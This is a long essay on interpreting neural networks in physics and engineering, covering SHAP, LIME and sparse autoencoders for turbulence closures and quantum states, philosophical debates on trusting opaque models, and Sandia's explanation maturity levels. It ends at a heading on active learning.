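In *Symbolic diagnostics to interpret and analyze neural network models*, Robertson, Parish and Ray at Sandia used sparse regression to analyse tensor-basis networks for hypersonic flow (above about five times the speed of sound), seeking formulas they could compare with turbulence theory. Their method builds on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which changes an input slightly many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them, giving the most weight to the points nearest the original input. They added a way to group points by their physics and choose typical ones to explain, and demonstrated the method on an artificial model and on detailed simulations of flow over a flat plate.

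A formula from LIME is valid only near the point it was fitted to, much like a tangent to a curve. For example, a formula for the flow close to a wall may describe the same network poorly farther out. Gambhir and colleagues warn that the result can also depend heavily on how the analyst changes the inputs and how quickly the weights fall with distance from the fitted point.

Formulas can also help when a closure works on its training flows but fails on others. *Data-enabled discovery of specific and generalisable turbulence closures* attributes such failures to networks that mix general flow physics with the quirks of one data set. The paper uses symbolic regression to split the learned correction into parts for the inner layer near the wall, the outer layer and the effect of pressure changes. An engineer can then keep the general part and refit the rest, which is hard when the same network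 weights encode both.

### Sharing out the credit for a prediction

An analyst may want to know only which inputs a prediction depends on. Shapley values, which come from game theory, answer this by revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, noting how much each changes the prediction, and averaging over every possible order. For input i, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

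where n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs.

Suppose a closure predicts a correction from the shear rate and the distance to the wall. It predicts 10 with neither input, 16 with the shear rate alone, 12 with the distance alone and 22 with both. The shear rate adds 6 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. The distance adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values sum to 12, which is the difference between the predictions with both inputs and with neither.

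With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, so programs usually approximate the sum. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The program also has to fill in the inputs missing from a set, often with values from elsewhere in the data. This can create impossible combinations, such as the shear rate found at a wall paired with a position in the middle of the channel.

Linked inputs cause another problem. If two inputs always have the same value, a network that uses only the first makes the same predictions as a network that averages the two. But if the program fills in each input separately, the first input gets all the credit in one network and half in the other. Each result describes its own network correctly, but neither shows which quantity matters in the flow.

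Sandia has applied SHAP to a closure trained on eight data sets. *Explainable Machine Learning for Data-Driven Turbulence Modeling in Compressible Fluid Flows*, by Balakrishnan, Rider and colleagues, describes how the team solved the flow with a standard closure, trained a network to correct the stress, put the correction into the flow program and solved again. The team stopped after ten rounds, before the results had fully converged. The corrections followed the trends in detailed simulations, even for a hump-shaped test case unlike the training flows, but some errors remained in the buffer layer, a thin region near the wall.

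Balakrishnan, in *Explainable Data-Driven RANS Closures for Turbulence Modeling*, reports that the shear components of the stress are critical for accuracy, particularly near walls and in hypersonic flow. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because shear stress is the main influence on the average velocity in flow along a wall. Both of these conference abstracts argue that SHAP makes engineers more confident in the closure, but neither gives any Shapley values or a test of them. The programme for ASME's May 2026 symposium lists a full paper by the team. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024), a review, found that most work on learned closures did not connect the predicted terms to the inputs.

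### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder analyses what happens inside a network, which Shapley values treat as a closed box. For each input, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. One possible reason, known as the superposition hypothesis, is that the network stores more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations.

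A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. From an activation vector h, it calculates a set of strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as

h′ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

where b is a fixed offset and each f is a feature direction of length 1. Training lowers the loss

L = Σ (‖h − h′‖² + λ‖z‖₁)

summed over many activation vectors. The part ‖h − h′‖² is the reconstruction error. The part λ‖z‖₁ is the sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Fixing the length of the directions stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

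The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active. Suppose an activation vector, measured from the offset, has length a and lies along one feature direction, and the autoencoder records that length as z. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 3, the value that Qi and Earls used, the autoencoder would record a length of 5 as 3.5 and would miss anything below 1.5. A smaller λ reduces this error but leaves more features active at once, which makes them harder to interpret.

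### Features in a quantum state

Qi and Earls trained sparse autoencoders on neural quantum states. The network they studied was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with two layers and 64 numbers per spin. It generates a configuration one spin at a time, so every sample is independent. They trained it only to lower the energy, then drew 20,000 configurations and trained an autoencoder with 256 features on the final layer's activations, without giving it any physical quantities.

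Qi and Earls began with an Ising model, a ring of 40 spins in which neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way. A sideways field of strength h opposes this alignment, and the spins line up only when h is below 1. The model has an exact solution, so they could check the network's energy against it. They also used a 6 × 6 Heisenberg antiferromagnet, in which neighbouring spins favour opposite directions, and checked its energy against a separate numerical method.

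For each feature, they averaged the strength over all sites and calculated its correlation with several observables. These are the best matches.

| System | Observable | Correlation (size) |
|---|---|---|
| Ising, h = 1.5 | Magnetization, the average spin | 0.99 |
| Ising, h = 1 | Size of the magnetization | 0.98 |
| Ising, h = 0.5 | Agreement between spins half a ring apart | 0.97 |
| Ising, changing in time | Magnetization | above 0.92 throughout |
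| Heisenberg, 6 × 6 | Staggered magnetization | 0.97 |
| Untrained network, h = 1.5 | Magnetization | 0.16 |

Chance can't explain such high values, because the best accidental correlation among 256 unrelated features and 20,000 independent configurations would be around 0.02. But the match with magnetization may be weak evidence. Magnetization is the average of the network's inputs, so a feature that was active wherever a spin pointed up would match it perfectly. The untrained network is a useful control, because a match that came from the architecture alone should appear there too. However, if its activations were much smaller than the trained network's, the same sparsity penalty could have removed the relevant feature. Staggered magnetization is better evidence. It reverses the sign of every other spin in a chessboard pattern, so a matching feature has to combine spin with position.

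The match at h = 0.5 can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose n of the 40 spins point against the rest, and no two of these n are exactly half a ring apart. The size of the magnetization is then 1 − n/20, and the agreement between spins half a ring apart is 1 − n/10. Both depend only on n, so a feature that tracked the number of misaligned spins would match either one. Qi and Earls don't claim that each feature corresponds to one observable.

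### Changing a feature

A correlation doesn't show that the network uses a feature, so Qi and Earls also changed the strength of the best-matching feature. They multiplied it by a factor α, left the other strengths alone, rebuilt the activation vector and ran the rest of the network. As α changed, the magnetization at h = 1.5 and the half-ring agreement at h = 0.5 each shifted smoothly in one direction, while the energy changed by less than 0.02% in both cases. The staggered magnetization of the Heisenberg model also responded smoothly.

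In the time-dependent case, the ring started with all spins down and the field at 1.5. One fixed feature tracked the magnetization throughout the short run. Tripling the feature's strength made the magnetization leave its starting value faster, and reversing the feature's sign kept the spins more aligned.

These interventions were small. Qi and Earls reweighted the old configurations instead of drawing new ones from the altered network, and reweighting works only while the original and altered states are similar. In the two cases with an energy figure, the effective number of samples stayed above 90% of the original. This mathematically limits the shift in either observable's average to a third of its usual spread between configurations. The autoencoder also seems to have rebuilt the activations fairly accurately, because a bad reconstruction would have made the weights uneven and lowered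 the effective number of samples.

Nearly equal energy levels don't explain the small change in energy in the Ising results. At h = 1.5, the ring's energy is about −67, so a 0.02% change is 0.013, and the next level is 1.0 higher. If the original state was exact, higher levels can make up at most 1.3% of the altered state. By the general limit for observables, that allows the magnetization to shift by up to 0.23. At h = 0.5, there are two nearly equal levels, made from the mostly-up and mostly-down patterns. Spins half a ring apart agree equally well in both patterns, so mixing the two levels would not change the observable that Qi and Earls shifted.

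The more likely reason is that, as in the two-level example, a small change to a state near the minimum can affect an observable much more than it affects the energy. Nearly equal energy levels could matter more in the Heisenberg model, since a finite antiferromagnet has excited states just above its ground state that can combine with it to give a staggered magnetization. Qi and Earls do not report the energy change for that intervention. They also did not study a system like the Hubbard model, where striped and superconducting states are very close in energy. In such a system, changing one feature might move a network much further between phases with little effect on its energy.

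Qi and Earls suggest that when an experiment has measured an observable but the true ground state is unknown, a physicist could adjust the matching feature until the network agrees with the measurement. In ASME's terms this would be calibration, so the same measurement could no longer serve as validation. Other observables might still be wrong, and the energy would give little indication of the error.

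### A simple state without a short sum

A feature that tracks magnetization helps to identify the state, but a full explanation of the network would have to reproduce every amplitude. Döschl and Bohrdt studied how complicated such an explanation has to be. Each spin σ is either +1 or −1, so any wave function with real amplitudes is a polynomial:

ψ = W + ΣAᵢσᵢ + ΣBᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + … + Fσ₁σ₂…σ_L

The order of a term is the number of spins it multiplies together. Physicists can recognise many phases from terms of order four or less, so they might hope to describe the state itself with a similarly short list of terms.

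Döschl and Bohrdt tested this with a network that uses only terms up to a chosen order. They applied it to a 4 × 4 antiferromagnet without a sideways field, whose lowest-energy state is an alternating pattern of up and down. With first-order terms, the network failed completely. The energy error was about 10% with terms up to order 8 and roughly 1% up to order 11, and it fell to about 0.1% only with all 16 orders. They also calculated the lowest energy that any network restricted to each order could reach, which ruled out poor training as the cause of these errors.

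Two spins are enough to show why. A state in which both point up has an amplitude of 1 for that configuration and 0 for the other three. Its polynomial is

¼(1 + σ₁)(1 + σ₂) = ¼(1 + σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₁σ₂)

All four terms are equally large, and leaving any of them out gives some forbidden configuration a nonzero amplitude. With 16 spins, there are 65,536 equally large terms.

The polynomial depends on how the physicist describes the state. If the physicist describes the same all-up state by the spins' sideways directions, every configuration has the same amplitude, and the polynomial is a single constant. Restricting the configurations can also simplify the polynomial. For the toric code, a model with four-spin interactions, Döschl and Bohrdt allowed only configurations that obey a conservation rule. The rule made many of the terms redundant, so terms above order 6 brought no further improvement,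 even though the model had 32 spins.

Networks can also do well without building up the high-order terms. A simple network with a different kind of neuron did well on the 4 × 4 magnet with a sideways field by setting the amplitudes of all but 17 configurations to zero. That is the same as its number of zero- and first-order terms, but explaining the network as a sum of correlations would miss how it works.

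Attempts to explain a quantum network with a few low-order correlations are therefore likely to fail in many cases, even when the physics is simple. Other compact explanations may still work. For example, the product (1 + σ₁)(1 + σ₂)… and the phrase "all spins up" are both short, even though the expanded sum is long.

### Weather and turbulence

Other groups have applied sparse autoencoders to weather and fluid models. Qi and Earls report that MacMillan and Ouellette found features related to cyclones in a weather network and amplified features to see how the forecast changed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found features related to enstrophy, a measure of swirl, in a foundation model for fluids, a general-purpose network meant for many kinds of problems. They present their work as a case study of the challenges of interpretability.

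The labels are harder to check in such models. Magnetization has an exact definition, whereas someone has to decide which weather counts as a cyclone and how well a feature must match it. Finding a cyclone feature would also not have revealed the failure of the networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms, because those networks had learned from many weak cyclones and could well have had such a feature. Checking whether the feature keeps activating more strongly as real storms intensify would be more useful.

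Researchers have taken attribution further in studies of turbulence near walls, where they train a network to predict the flow and use SHAP to find the regions that matter most to its predictions. *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues, 2026) compared these regions with the structures fluid dynamicists usually look for, such as vortices, and found that the two largely overlapped. The selected fluid outside the usual structures had less energy but higher surprisal, meaning that its velocity was less probable given the state of the flow. Near the wall, SHAP was about 11 times more likely to select high-surprisal fluid than low-surprisal fluid of similar energy, and about 5 times more likely at a similar distance from the wall.

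This result is more interesting than a match with a textbook quantity, because the usual criteria had missed part of what the network relied on. But it may reveal more about prediction than about turbulence. A network depends most on information it can't infer from the rest of the flow, so improbable regions could matter to its forecast without doing much to sustain the turbulence.

One way to find out is to act on those regions. *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (2025) describes control policies that change the conditions at the wall to suppress regions with high SHAP values, and reports that they worked well. The paper acknowledges that Shapley values have theoretical limits, but cites earlier tests in which they detected causal links even when one variable acted through another, or when two variables shared a cause or an effect. It also acknowledges that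 controlling the flow may change the SHAP values, which came from a network trained on uncontrolled flow. The policies' success is good evidence that the regions are worth targeting, but weaker evidence that the individual SHAP values are accurate, because approximate values could be enough to identify useful targets.

### Testing an explanation

Some explanations show only what the analyst thought to look for. In probing, an analyst trains a simple model to predict a known quantity, such as the mass of a particle jet, from a network's activations. Gambhir and colleagues point out that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, and that a failed probe may only have been badly trained. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish between verifying a concept the analyst already has in mind and discovering a new one, and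 say that verifying is usually easy. Qi and Earls went beyond probing by using an autoencoder without labels and altering the features. But they still picked out the feature that best matched each observable on a short list, and most of the 256 features remain uninterpreted.

An explanation can also fail outside the cases used to find it. In *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) trained a network on measurements of a square array of atoms. The network revealed an unexpected group of states within a known phase, in which only the corners of the array were ordered. Symbolic regression then found a short formula, x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃, where each x is the measured state of a corner atom. The formula separated the new states from the rest of that phase, but it was also positive in two other phases, star and checkerboard,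 which the team had left out of the search. The team subtracted a term for order along the edges and in the interior, and the corrected formula picked out only the new states. Because the explanation was a formula, the team could test it on the other phases, see the failure and fix it.

Similar doubts apply to attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer links each part of its input to the others. Gambhir and colleagues think it is unclear how faithfully these maps reflect the network's calculation, though researchers often treat them as a record of its reasoning. Wetzel and colleagues discuss two articles that object to interpretability research as a whole, arguing that "interpretability" is too vague a term to define a real problem and that even linear models are not automatically interpretable. Wetzel and colleagues reply that researchers can interpret deep networks in specific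 respects, provided they state which kind of interpretation they mean.

Specific claims can also be tested. If a feature is supposed to represent magnetization, changing it should alter the magnetization more than it alters unrelated observables, and the same should hold for autoencoders trained from other random starts. If a method is supposed to reveal what a network has learned, its results should change when the analyst scrambles the weights. If a polynomial is supposed to explain a turbulence closure, an engineer can put it into the flow program in place of the network and compare the friction and heating at the wall. This is a harder test than comparing the two on stored data because errors feed back into later predictions, as in the molecular simulations. If the results differ by more than the design can tolerate, the polynomial may still be a useful guide to the network, but a reviewer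 can't use it as grounds for approving the network.

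## When interpretability should be required

Someone who can't get a faithful explanation of a neural network still has to decide whether to use it. They may have to go back to a cruder model if they reject it, but accepting it means relying on tests that may share a flaw with the training data. Philosophers, computer scientists and physicists disagree about how much the lack of an explanation should count against using the network.

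### A reliable process need not be understood

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every step that matters to justifying its result. By this definition, most scientific computing is opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for trust* that a programmer who knows the processor well could justify each step of a program that only prints "hello world". Nobody could do this for a large simulation, because it has too many steps to check. If justification required checking them all, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of their own simulations.

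Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a view they call computational reliabilism. Its main premise is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which makes a good cup today and will probably make another tomorrow, whether or not the drinker knows how it works. The other premise is that evidence from outside a computation can show that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgement. They consider the first strong because it rests on mathematics, and the last weak because experts can be idiosyncratic. A researcher also needs a reason to trust each check, and that reason may need support of its own. Durán and Formanek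 admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

In robustness analysis, researchers build several models of the same thing and look for a result that all of them share. *Grounds for trust* compares two epidemic models of Italy, one that follows simulated individuals and one that divides the population into cells linked by travel. The models have to differ in structure, not just in parameters or starting conditions. By this standard, agreement between networks that differ only in their random starts, as in the withheld-storm experiment, is not evidence of robustness.

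Humphreys objects that judging an algorithm by how often it succeeds leaves out how bad its failures are. An algorithm may be right almost every time and still make one error so serious that nobody should call it reliable afterward. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a real challenge and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket. Part of the rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. On Ariane 5, the software had to convert a number representing the horizontal velocity to 16 bits, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was larger, so the conversion failed, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

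Durán replies that scientists need rules for revising their trust, and should not simply withdraw it after one bad error. They should first run the algorithm again. If the error does not recur, it was probably bad luck. If it recurs, they should find out which evidence for the algorithm's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Evidence gathered under one set of conditions may be inadequate under another, and scientists can then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody fixes the algorithm. They should replace incorrect evidence when better evidence is available. For missing evidence, Durán relies on debate and scrutiny among scientists and users.

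These rules help less with neural networks than with other software. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly every error would recur on a second run and look systematic. The other rules mostly apply after someone has noticed an error or a change in conditions. Durán acknowledges that they probably won't cover every case. An engineer reading the Ariane code could have found the conversion and asked how large the velocity might get. A network has no such line of code, so its users depend more heavily on testing it under new conditions before using it in them. Testing the Ariane software with Ariane 5's trajectory would also have saved the rocket.

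Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* raises a different objection. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, but that work comes from colleagues who can take responsibility for it. A network can't take responsibility, so reliance on an opaque one is blind. A reliabilist can fairly answer that the people who tested the network are responsible for their tests, but nobody can vouch for the network's behaviour outside those tests.

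### Whether a network is an instrument

Scientists often describe neural networks as instruments, and people used some instruments long before they understood them. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody had an adequate theory of refraction. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that this is no precedent for neural networks. A telescope or a Geiger counter works through a physical process that connects it to the world. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees electrons in a gas, and these free more electrons until there is enough charge to detect, whether or not the user understands the process.

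A simulation has no physical connection to what it describes. According to Duede, scientists trust it because they know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. A neural network is also a calculation, but nobody knows which principles, if any, it applies. It also differs from a human expert, whose reasons other experts can examine.

Duede also argues that accuracy on test data is not enough by itself. In many real data sets, extreme events are common enough to matter but too varied for any test set to cover. Networks with equal test scores can also behave very differently in use, as the weather networks did when applied to a strong cyclone.

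Testing can justify trust in a neural network, as it can in a thermometer, but a network needs many more tests, especially if it has many inputs. Mercury expands almost evenly, so two marks, at the freezing and boiling points of water, fix the whole scale between them. Two tests of a network reveal little about the inputs in between unless the tester knows how quickly its output can vary. Duede briefly distinguishes the two on the grounds that a network is a mathematical function, while a thermometer works by a physical process. The difference affects how much testing each needs, so it is one of degree and smaller than Duede suggests.

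Duede does not conclude that scientists should avoid neural networks. The networks' successes are good evidence that trust in them can be justified. Experiments on the networks may become a new source of justification, but the methods are still immature. Opacity doesn't matter where each output can be checked independently, as when a conventional solver refines a network's first guess.

### Evidence for the link

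The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that scientists are mainly limited in what they can learn from a model by a lack of evidence linking it to the phenomenon, and that opacity is often the wrong thing to worry about. One example is a network, discussed by Durán, that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. Its developers claimed to have found a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. But no accepted theory connects the curve of a person's mouth with crime, so the network's accuracy was poor evidence about criminality. Replacing the network with a short, readable formula based on the same facial measurements would not have made the evidence better.

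However, people may not know which link needs evidence until they know what the network responds to. Durán also mentions a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that relied on snow in the background. Biologists have excellent evidence that the two animals differ in build, but this evidence was irrelevant because the classifier didn't use those differences. A defender of Sullivan's position can reply that putting a husky in the snow and seeing whether the answer changes would reveal the problem without anyone looking inside the network. That works, but only once somebody suspects the snow, and inspecting the network can give them a reason to.

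### Using a model people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that an explanation of a black box is a simpler model of it. Unless that model matches the black box everywhere, which would make the black box unnecessary, it is wrong in some cases, and these may be the important ones. She also argued that interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes, particularly when the inputs already have clear meanings.

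The aerofoil network supports the second premise. At small angles, the lift coefficient of a symmetrical wing section rises by about 0.11 per degree, so an engineer could get a good first estimate of the lift with one multiplication. A table with interpolation would capture most of what that estimate misses, because the network has only two inputs.

The argument is much weaker for predicting the pressure at thousands of points on a car, for which nobody knows a short formula. Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a model simple enough to read can represent fewer kinds of pattern. A rule requiring engineers to use a readable but less accurate model of a safety-critical part could make the part more dangerous. Rudin was also writing largely about decisions such as sentencing, which have no equivalent of a wind-tunnel test.

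This objection is weaker if the rule requires teams to justify using a network instead of banning networks. A team would try a readable model first and move to a network only if the readable one was not accurate enough. Gambhir and colleagues similarly write that the best choice is often the most interpretable model that can still capture the features of interest.

### Letting the task decide

Gambhir and colleagues hold that the need for understanding depends on the task. They accept an opaque surrogate if it reproduces the original model accurately and its users can explain where it works and why it fails. A surrogate therefore needs explainability more than interpretability. A discovery needs a lot of both, because other scientists must be able to check the result and must relate it to existing knowledge before calling it new.

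A physical reason for a surrogate's failure is more useful than a record of the failure. If a team knows that its aerofoil network fails at angles above 10° because air separates from the wing, it can expect failures at smaller angles on a wing roughened by ice, where the air separates sooner. A sceptic could still say that this is validation rather than explainability, because the team can find the reason by using the original simulator and testing the surrogate in different conditions, without learning how the network works.

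Gambhir and colleagues advise people to decide beforehand what they will do with an explanation. Otherwise, they may accept the findings they expected and explain away the others. If no possible set of Shapley values would change a decision, there is little point in calculating them.

### When a short equation explains nothing

A model may be easy to read without explaining what it models. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) reviews 16 works on finding equations from data. All 16 connected interpretability with sparsity, meaning a short formula made of familiar functions, but only two also connected it with a physical mechanism. Rowan and Doostan think interpretability depends on the mechanism. They call a learned model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills a known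 gap in a model derived from those principles.

One of their examples is a formula for how far a force F bends a beam that is fixed at one end:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when the beam bends far. The engineer would also see that the formula can't hold for large forces. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.01, with the force in newtons and the bending in millimetres, the formula predicts that a force of 150 newtons bends the beam no further than 50 newtons does. The engineer can interpret the formula mostly because of what they know about beams. If F is instead the hours a student spends preparing for a test and u is the student's score relative to the average, the formula is just as short, but it is no longer clear what its terms mean or where it stops working.

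Rowan and Doostan count a formula for the energy stored in a stretched rubber-like material as interpretable, even if it is long and ugly or a whole neural network, because its role in the theory is clear. By contrast, they imagine an equation for a chemical in a moving fluid that has terms for the chemical being carried along, spreading out and reacting, plus a short extra term. This term is the concentration multiplied by its gradient, and nobody can say what process would produce it.

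This definition is too broad for engineers who have to oversee a model. They can know that a network with a million weights represents stored energy and still not know what it will predict for a large stretch. Knowing what the network represents does allow some checks, because rotating the material must not change its energy. Rowan and Doostan are also concerned with scientific knowledge rather than safety, and they deny that a readable model necessarily works better outside its data.

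Their definition also implies that a new basic law can't be interpretable when someone discovers it, because there is nothing deeper to derive it from. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but nobody could explain them until Newton derived them about 70 years later. This seems to contradict Gambhir and colleagues' requirements for a discovery. The conflict is partly over terminology, because what Rowan and Doostan call interpretability is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability. But a strict explainability requirement would have disqualified Kepler. It is more sensible to require discoverers to state a result clearly enough for others to test it and perhaps derive it later. This is why Rowan and Doostan value short equations, which are far more likely to be the result of a derivation than the formula for a deep network is.

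### What Sandia and Jakeman ask for

Sandia has tried to turn the requirement for explanation into levels like those of its maturity model. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a draft of these levels.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's influence on the decision | Minimal | Some | High | Makes the decision |
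| Consequences | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Reason for using a black box | Not required | Partial answer | Full answer | Rigorous answer |
| Explanations | None | Some, for single predictions or the whole model | Both kinds, applied and assessed | Both kinds, comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Review | Judgement only | Informal, within the institution | Formal, by people in the institution but outside the team | Independent, from outside the institution |
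| Assumptions that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | Relied on | Many strong ones | Some | No significant ones |

The row on black boxes requires a team to say why a more complex model is better than a readable one. Goode and colleagues write that they do not want to force anyone to use a "clear box", but they do want people to justify using a black box. A team would struggle to justify one for the lift of the aerofoil, but for a car's pressure field it could show how much accuracy a simpler model loses.

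In the row on explanations, the important change comes at level 2, where the team must assess its explanations as well as produce them. An explanation only approximates the model, so it can sound plausible and still be wrong. However, the draft sets no pass mark, and Goode and colleagues note that there are no agreed standards for explanations and few people work on assessing them. Two assessors could therefore reasonably give the same explanation different levels.

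The row on review closely follows the 2007 maturity model. Outside reviewers are particularly useful here because a team that expects its network to have learned sensible physics may too readily accept an explanation that supports that expectation.

The last row is probably the hardest to satisfy. At level 3, a team can no longer assume that the network relies on reasonable relationships and has to show that it does. Current methods are far from able to show this for a deep network, since most features remained uninterpreted even in the small quantum network Qi and Earls studied. The draft therefore comes close to Rudin's position in practice for the highest stakes, although it bans nothing.

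The abstract of a later poster, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (2025), describes the ability to interpret a model as a requirement in high-consequence uses. The team has not settled the maturity levels, however. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues still label them "current state" on the poster and say they want to develop new ways of assessing explanations.

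The last of Jakeman and colleagues' 16 recommendations is to explain how a model reaches its predictions. They ask modellers to describe the features of the model's structure and how it makes decisions. A modeller who claims that a model is especially interpretable should say in what respect, such as having few terms, and support the claim with numbers. They add that even a linear model, whose coefficients show how much each input matters, becomes hard to understand when it has thousands of coefficients. They want each research community to set its own criteria.

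The recommendation covers several activities. An expert might read a model that is simple enough, or fit a second model to explain the first. Jakeman and colleagues also mention testing a model's robustness to changes in its inputs and parameters, and checking that predicted changes match the behaviour of the real system. A modeller of the Humboldt Glacier, for example, could increase the friction at the bed and check that the ice slows. This is a good test, but it doesn't involve looking inside the network, so a team could follow much of the recommendation while the network stayed opaque. Unlike Sandia's draft, the recommendation doesn't become stricter as the stakes rise. Neither document says what a team should do if the explanation looks wrong.

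### Five cases

Requiring interpretability makes the most sense when inspecting a model could reveal something that more testing could not, and when the finding would change what people do. Uses differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

**A surrogate inside its validation domain.** Computational reliabilism is most convincing in cases like the car surrogate, when it is used on the family of 16-parameter designs it was trained for. An engineer who doubts a prediction can run the simulator on that design, so inspection can reveal almost nothing that testing could not, but it can save time. Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values of 16 parameters would take 65,536 simulations, or about 150 years at 20 hours each. If an attribution method suggested that the network ignored the slope of the rear window, the engineer could start with a few pairs of simulations that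 vary that slope. If the simulations confirmed the problem, the team would add training runs and retrain. If they showed that the predictions were accurate, the odd explanation would be no reason to stop using the network.

If the designer uses the same surrogate network for a sport utility vehicle, the old test results no longer apply. New simulations are still the best evidence if the team can afford them. If it can't, inspecting the network might show that it depends on something peculiar to the original vehicle family, such as a fixed position for the rear edge of the roof. Further testing on that family would not reveal this, because the edge never moves. The team should then go back to the simulator for the new vehicle, but it could keep using the network for the original family, as Durán's rule about changed conditions suggests. A reassuring explanation should count for much less than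 an alarming one, because even a relationship that makes physical sense may fail under new conditions, and current methods usually explain only part of a network.

When a model is trained only on measurements and there is no simulator to check it against, the team usually tests it on measurements from the same source as the training data. Suppose a laboratory trains a network to find faulty parts from their electrical signals, but measured most of the faulty parts on one machine. The network could score well by recognising the machine instead of the faults, and more test data collected in the same way would not reveal the problem. Grosso and colleagues describe a similar danger in particle physics, where a classifier may rely on a drift in the detector's calibration instead of the physics of the collisions.

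Measuring good and faulty parts on both machines would expose the problem, but someone first has to suspect the machine. Inspecting the network could point to it, for example by showing that the network relies on the signal from before the test pulse reaches the part. The laboratory would then have to discard its earlier scores, make those measurements and retrain. In the meantime, it should use another method to decide which parts to accept. This is the strongest case for requiring some inspection of engineering models, even at moderate stakes.

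When a trained network represents a quantum state with no exact answer, physicists can calculate by sampling whether the state contains stripes or paired electrons, without interpreting the network. Those results don't show whether the network's design favoured one of them, and the dispute over the Hubbard model showed that the energy doesn't either. In that dispute, it helped to know which kinds of order each network's last stage could easily describe. Physicists learned this by studying the design, which is easier to understand than the trained weights.

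A physicist who finds such a bias should train a network with a different design, or one that enforces the symmetries the first network broke. If the amount of pairing then changes substantially while the energies agree within their likely errors, the physicist should report the phase as undecided. The energy is still a valid upper limit on the true minimum.

**A claimed discovery.** Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for formulas in data on orbits and returns an energy of

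V = −GMm/r + α/r³

where r is the distance between two bodies, M and m are their masses and G is the gravitational constant. The first term is Newton's. A physicist in Newton's position could blame the second on the way the program scores simplicity, trust the program less, or conclude that Newtonian gravity is incomplete. More data of the same kind would give a more precise value of α, but would not explain where the term came from.

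A physicist who can see the term can look for mechanisms that would produce it and work out how to tell them apart. A slightly flattened Sun would produce an inverse-cube term under Newton's law, and so does general relativity. Either would make a planet's elliptical orbit turn slowly. For nearly circular orbits, the turn per orbit is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the Sun if the Sun is flattened, but to the distance itself in general relativity. The Earth is about 2.6 times as far from the Sun as Mercury, so its orbit should turn about 7 times less per revolution in the first case and 2.6 times less in the second. It would be hard to arrive at this test from an opaque network that only predicted orbits better than Newton's law.

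If the term disappeared when the physicist left out the data from one telescope, the physicist should withdraw the claim. If it survived but fitted no known mechanism, the physicist could still do as Kepler did and publish it as a regularity for others to test and try to explain.

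## Models that choose experiments

A physicist testing a new term in a law of gravity has to decide what to measure next. In some laboratories, a model now plays a large part in that decision. Its errors then affect which measurements the laboratory takes, as well as how people interpret them.

### The loop and where people can step in

Computer scientists call this way of working active learning. It is a loop with four steps:

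1. The model predicts the result of every experiment on a list of candidates.
2. A selection rule picks the next experiment, such as the one with the best predicted result or the one with the most uncertain prediction.
3. People or robots carry out the experiment, and a person or a program works out what the raw measurements mean.
4. The team adds the result to the data and retrains the model.

Before the loop starts, people decide what goes on the list and what the rule should favour. They can require human approval for experiments that are dangerous, expensive or impossible to repeat. They can also check the program's interpretation of a measurement before adding it to the data, since a wrong result will influence later choices. After the loop ends, they decide what to claim.

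The rule for choosing experiments has to balance testing the candidates with the best predictions against testing those with the most uncertain ones. A team that tests only the best predictions may never find out where the model's predictions are too pessimistic, while testing only the most uncertain may teach the team a lot about candidates that nobody wants. Grosso and colleagues list this balance among the challenges of active learning in physics, along with checking that adaptive choices don't bias the statistics.

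### Why the top candidate disappoints

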